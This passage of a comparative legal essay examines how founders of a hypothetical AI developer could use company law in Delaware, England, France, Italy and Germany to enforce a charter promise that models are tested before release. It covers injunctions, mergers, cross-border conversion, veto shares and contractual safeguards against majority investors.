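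Under section 40 of the *Companies Act 2006*, any shareholder in an English company can ask a court to restrain the directors from an act beyond their powers, and the court can grant a temporary injunction within days. The right does not cover acts that fulfil an existing legal obligation, so directors who first sign a contract to deliver the model to a customer have a defence. After the release, any claim for damages belongs to the company. The investors may be able to end that claim by voting to forgive the directors, which normally takes a simple majority.

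Delaware's courts are also fast in urgent company cases. The founders own well over the 2% needed to enforce the directors' balancing duty, but their better claim is that the release breaches the charter. A board can lawfully balance profit against the public's interests in many ways, whereas this charter forbids an untested release. The claim would be just as good in an ordinary Delaware company, so the founders gain more from the charter's specific wording than from PBC status.

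In France, the founders can ask for an urgent order to prevent imminent harm or a plainly unlawful act. Getting the directors' decision annulled would be harder. Under the Ministère de la Justice's *Ordonnance no 2025-229 du 12 mars 2025* (2025), a breach of the charter does not make a decision void unless a statute or, in an SAS, the charter itself provides otherwise. Even then, the claimant must show that the breach harmed the interest the rule protects and affected the decision, and the court must find that annulment would not harm the company excessively. The claimant generally has two years to sue, but annulment would not recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

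If Lantern is a *société à mission*, any interested person can ask a court to stop it from calling itself one. The claimant might have to wait up to two years for good evidence, until the verifier's report comes out.

In Italy, shareholders with a tenth of an unlisted SpA can report serious irregularities to a court, which can order an inspection and, in the worst cases, replace the directors with an administrator. Lantern's founders own enough shares to make such a report, but the irregularity must be capable of harming the company. In an Srl, a single member can sue the directors and ask for their urgent removal. Outsiders can complain to the competition authority, AGCM, if Lantern has advertised its tests or uses the name *società benefit*. AGCM took almost a year to fine the poultry producer Fileni after opening its investigation.

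The founders of a GmbH are in a weaker position than their blocking vote suggests. A briefing by the German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2020), explains that managing directors who go beyond the object in the charter breach their duty, but their acts remain valid. Lantern's customers would therefore keep their licences. The directors would be jointly liable for up to five years for any loss to the company, but an early release may well make a profit instead. Shareholders normally vote on whether the company should sue, although a founder may be able to sue on its behalf if the investors refuse.

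Shareholders in a GmbH can instruct the directors by a simple majority, so the investors could also pass a resolution to release just this one model without tests. Germany's Federal Court of Justice distinguishes between resolutions that depart from the charter once and those that create a lasting state of affairs, according to PwC's *Satzungsdurchbrechende Gesellschafterbeschlüsse bei der GmbH*. A lasting departure must meet all the requirements for a charter amendment. In the case PwC describes, the court upheld the dismissal of a managing director as a one-off departure.

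A release happens once but its effects last, so it is unclear whether the resolution would count as a one-off breach of the charter or a continuing one. The founders should assume it is a one-off breach and challenge it at once, because such a breach generally stands unless a shareholder contests it in time, usually within about a month.

All these remedies depend on someone who has the right to sue and wants to. Fleischer expects few shareholders to sue over a neglected public benefit when they have lost no money. Lantern's founders happen to care about the tests, but if they had sold their shares the year before, most of these claims would still exist and nobody would bring them.

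### Sale and merger

The investors can sell their 70% to the competitor, but this achieves little in England or Germany, because the promise stays in the charter and the competitor faces the same thresholds as the investors did. A buyer will therefore want the founders' shares as well.

The founders may have to sell. Investors often insist on a drag-along clause, which lets a majority that accepts an offer force everyone else to sell on the same terms. The buyer then owns every share and can delete the promise, as Google could have done at DeepMind. For a company that relies on a blocking minority, this may be the most dangerous clause in the investment agreement, and it usually appears separately from the terms about the mission.

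The buyer can also purchase the models instead of the shares, since Lantern's charter does not bind their new owner.

In a merger, the absorbed company disappears along with its charter. Approving a merger usually takes the same majority as amending the charter, so the option to merge rarely gives investors a power they lacked. French law makes a completed merger hard to undo. Under the 2025 ordinance, opponents can challenge it only within six months of the last required registration, and only on the ground that one of the shareholder votes on the merger was void or a required declaration is missing. If the companies can still correct the fault, the court must give them time.

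### Moving to another EU country

Directive (EU) 2019/2121 lets a limited company convert into a company of another member state without closing down. The company keeps its contracts, property and debts, but the new country's company law then applies to it. A French SA could become a Dutch company this way. English companies lost access to such procedures when the United Kingdom left the EU.

The company publishes its plan, including its new charter, at least a month before the shareholders vote. Each country sets the required majority between two thirds and 90% of the votes or capital represented at the meeting. Germany requires three quarters, so the investors, with 70%, lose there again, but they can succeed in countries that chose the two-thirds minimum. An authority in the country of departure then has three months to check the conversion, and can take three more if it suspects abuse.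 Once the conversion has taken effect, nobody can have it declared void.

Shareholders who vote against the move can sell their shares for adequate cash compensation. Lantern's founders would again be entitled to about €300 million, with no argument about whether the object has changed. Investors who could delete the promise at home would find moving abroad a slow and expensive way to get the same result.

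A cross-border conversion would be more useful to investors in an SAS whose charter requires unanimity to change the mission. They might argue that the directive bars countries from requiring more than 90% approval for a conversion, and that the new charter, which omits the promise, is part of the conversion plan. The founders would answer that the cap limits what national law may require, not what shareholders have agreed. It is hard to predict who would win, and unclear whether the authority could stop the move as an abuse, because the directive tells authorities to look for attempts to evade the law, and the investors would be escaping their own charter.

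A company loses its mission status when it moves to another country, because *società benefit* and *société à mission* exist only under Italian and French law. An Italian company that converts into a French SAS can copy its aims into the new charter, but to become a *société à mission* it must also set up a mission committee or officer and declare the new status. Germany has no equivalent status. In either country, the promise to test models can remain as an ordinary charter clause if the shareholders who approve the new charter choose to keep it.

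### Why a team in Berlin can choose Delaware

Lantern's founders could have avoided European company law from the start by incorporating in Delaware, which does not require a company's directors, staff or offices to be in the state. They would have filed a short charter and appointed a local agent to receive official letters. Germany recognises US companies under a friendship treaty signed in 1954, so a team in Berlin can work for a Delaware PBC. Delaware law would then have governed the directors' duties and the shareholders' votes. German employment law would still have protected the staff, the company would probably have paid German tax if its managers worked in Germany, and the EU's AI Act would have applied to the models it sold in Europe.

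Other countries may be less accommodating. Italy's own rules apply Italian law to a foreign company that is run from Italy or does its main business there, although a treaty with the United States may change the result.

A company that already exists in Europe usually moves to Delaware by a share swap, because the directive covers only conversions within the EU. The shareholders set up a Delaware company and exchange their European shares for shares in it. The European company becomes a subsidiary and keeps its old charter. If all of Lantern's shareholders take part, its new parent can delete the testing promise with a single signature, even in a GmbH. The founders can prevent this by refusing to swap, unless they have signed an agreement that obliges them to. If they want to swap and keep the promise, they need to put it in the parent's charter first.

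### The results

The table assumes the default rules and a 70% vote for the investors.

| Company | Votes needed to delete the promise | Who wins | Who can act over an untested release | Vote to move to another EU country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware PBC | Majority of all votes, after the board proposes it | Investors | Shareholders | Outside the directive |
| English company | 75% of votes cast | Founders | Any shareholder before the release, mainly the company afterwards | Outside the directive |
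| UK CIC | 75% of votes cast, and the regulator for its objects | Founders | The same, and the regulator | Outside the directive |
| French SA | Two thirds of votes cast | Investors | Shareholders; any interested person over the mission name | At least two thirds |
| French SAS | Set by the charter, at least a majority of votes cast | Depends on the charter | The same, with annulment if the charter allows it | At least two thirds |
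| Italian SpA | More than half the capital, or two thirds of those present at a second meeting | Investors | Holders of a tenth (inspection) or a fifth (damages); AGCM over misleading claims | At least two thirds |
| Italian Srl | Half the capital | Investors | Any member; AGCM over misleading claims | At least two thirds |
| German GmbH | Three quarters of votes cast | Founders | The company, or sometimes a member on its behalf | Three quarters |

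### Where Europe is stronger and where it is weaker

England and Germany protect a minority's mission better than Delaware does, because shareholders with a quarter of the votes, or slightly more, can keep it in place. France and Italy give outsiders a role that Delaware's statute denies them, but only over a name or misleading conduct. Shareholders who oppose a move abroad can also exit for cash, which is an advantage over Delaware, where the equivalent right was abolished for companies that give up PBC status.

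Delaware law gives founders more flexibility than the French SA does. A Delaware charter can require a higher majority or create a class of shares whose main right is to choose directors, as Anthropic's does. A French SA seems unable to raise the two-thirds majority, so its founders would need indirect protection. For example, under French Business Law's *Article L225-99*, a decision to change the rights of one class of shares becomes final only when that class approves it. This protects the class's own rights, but a class probably could not use it to defend a purpose clause that applies to the whole company.

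An Italian Srl makes it easiest to keep the investors from winning. Its charter can give one member special rights over the company's management, and by default, changing those rights requires every member's consent. A safety institute with such a right over model releases would be in a strong position even with a tiny share.

In a GmbH, a veto share can protect the founders' promise after their stake falls below a quarter. For example, the charter of the petition platform openPetition (2022) provides for a "control shareholder" who monitors whether the company respects the principles in its object clause and prevents charter amendments that contradict them. The protected provisions include the company's special purpose, the division of its shares into two classes and the clause on the control shareholder itself. Lantern could copy this and add the power to stop a release.

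The German veto share carries some legal risk. *Der Vorschlag einer „Gesellschaft mit beschränkter Haftung mit gebundenem Vermögen“* (Donner 2022) lists questions that other lawyers have raised about it. A court might treat the share as an attempt to evade the rule that members must always be able to change their charter, or might decide that a shareholder's duty of loyalty forbids a particular veto. The second risk is more realistic for an AI developer. If Lantern would go bankrupt without releasing its model next week, a foundation that blocks the release may have to justify its veto in court.

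The founders and investors could also sign a private contract to vote against any change to the testing promise. This would work even in a French SA as long as the signatories kept their shares, but a new investor would not be bound until they signed too. In an Italian SpA, such voting agreements last at most five years, though the parties can renew them.

Lantern could also promise the testing laboratory that it will not release an untested model, and agree to pay a fixed sum if it does. The laboratory could then sue without owning shares, and deleting the clause from the charter would not affect its rights. The contract should also oblige Lantern to give notice before each release and to impose the same terms on anyone who buys the models. The laboratory could still agree to cancel the contract, perhaps because Lantern is its largest customer, so the founders would do better to have Lantern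 make the promise to a body it doesn't pay.
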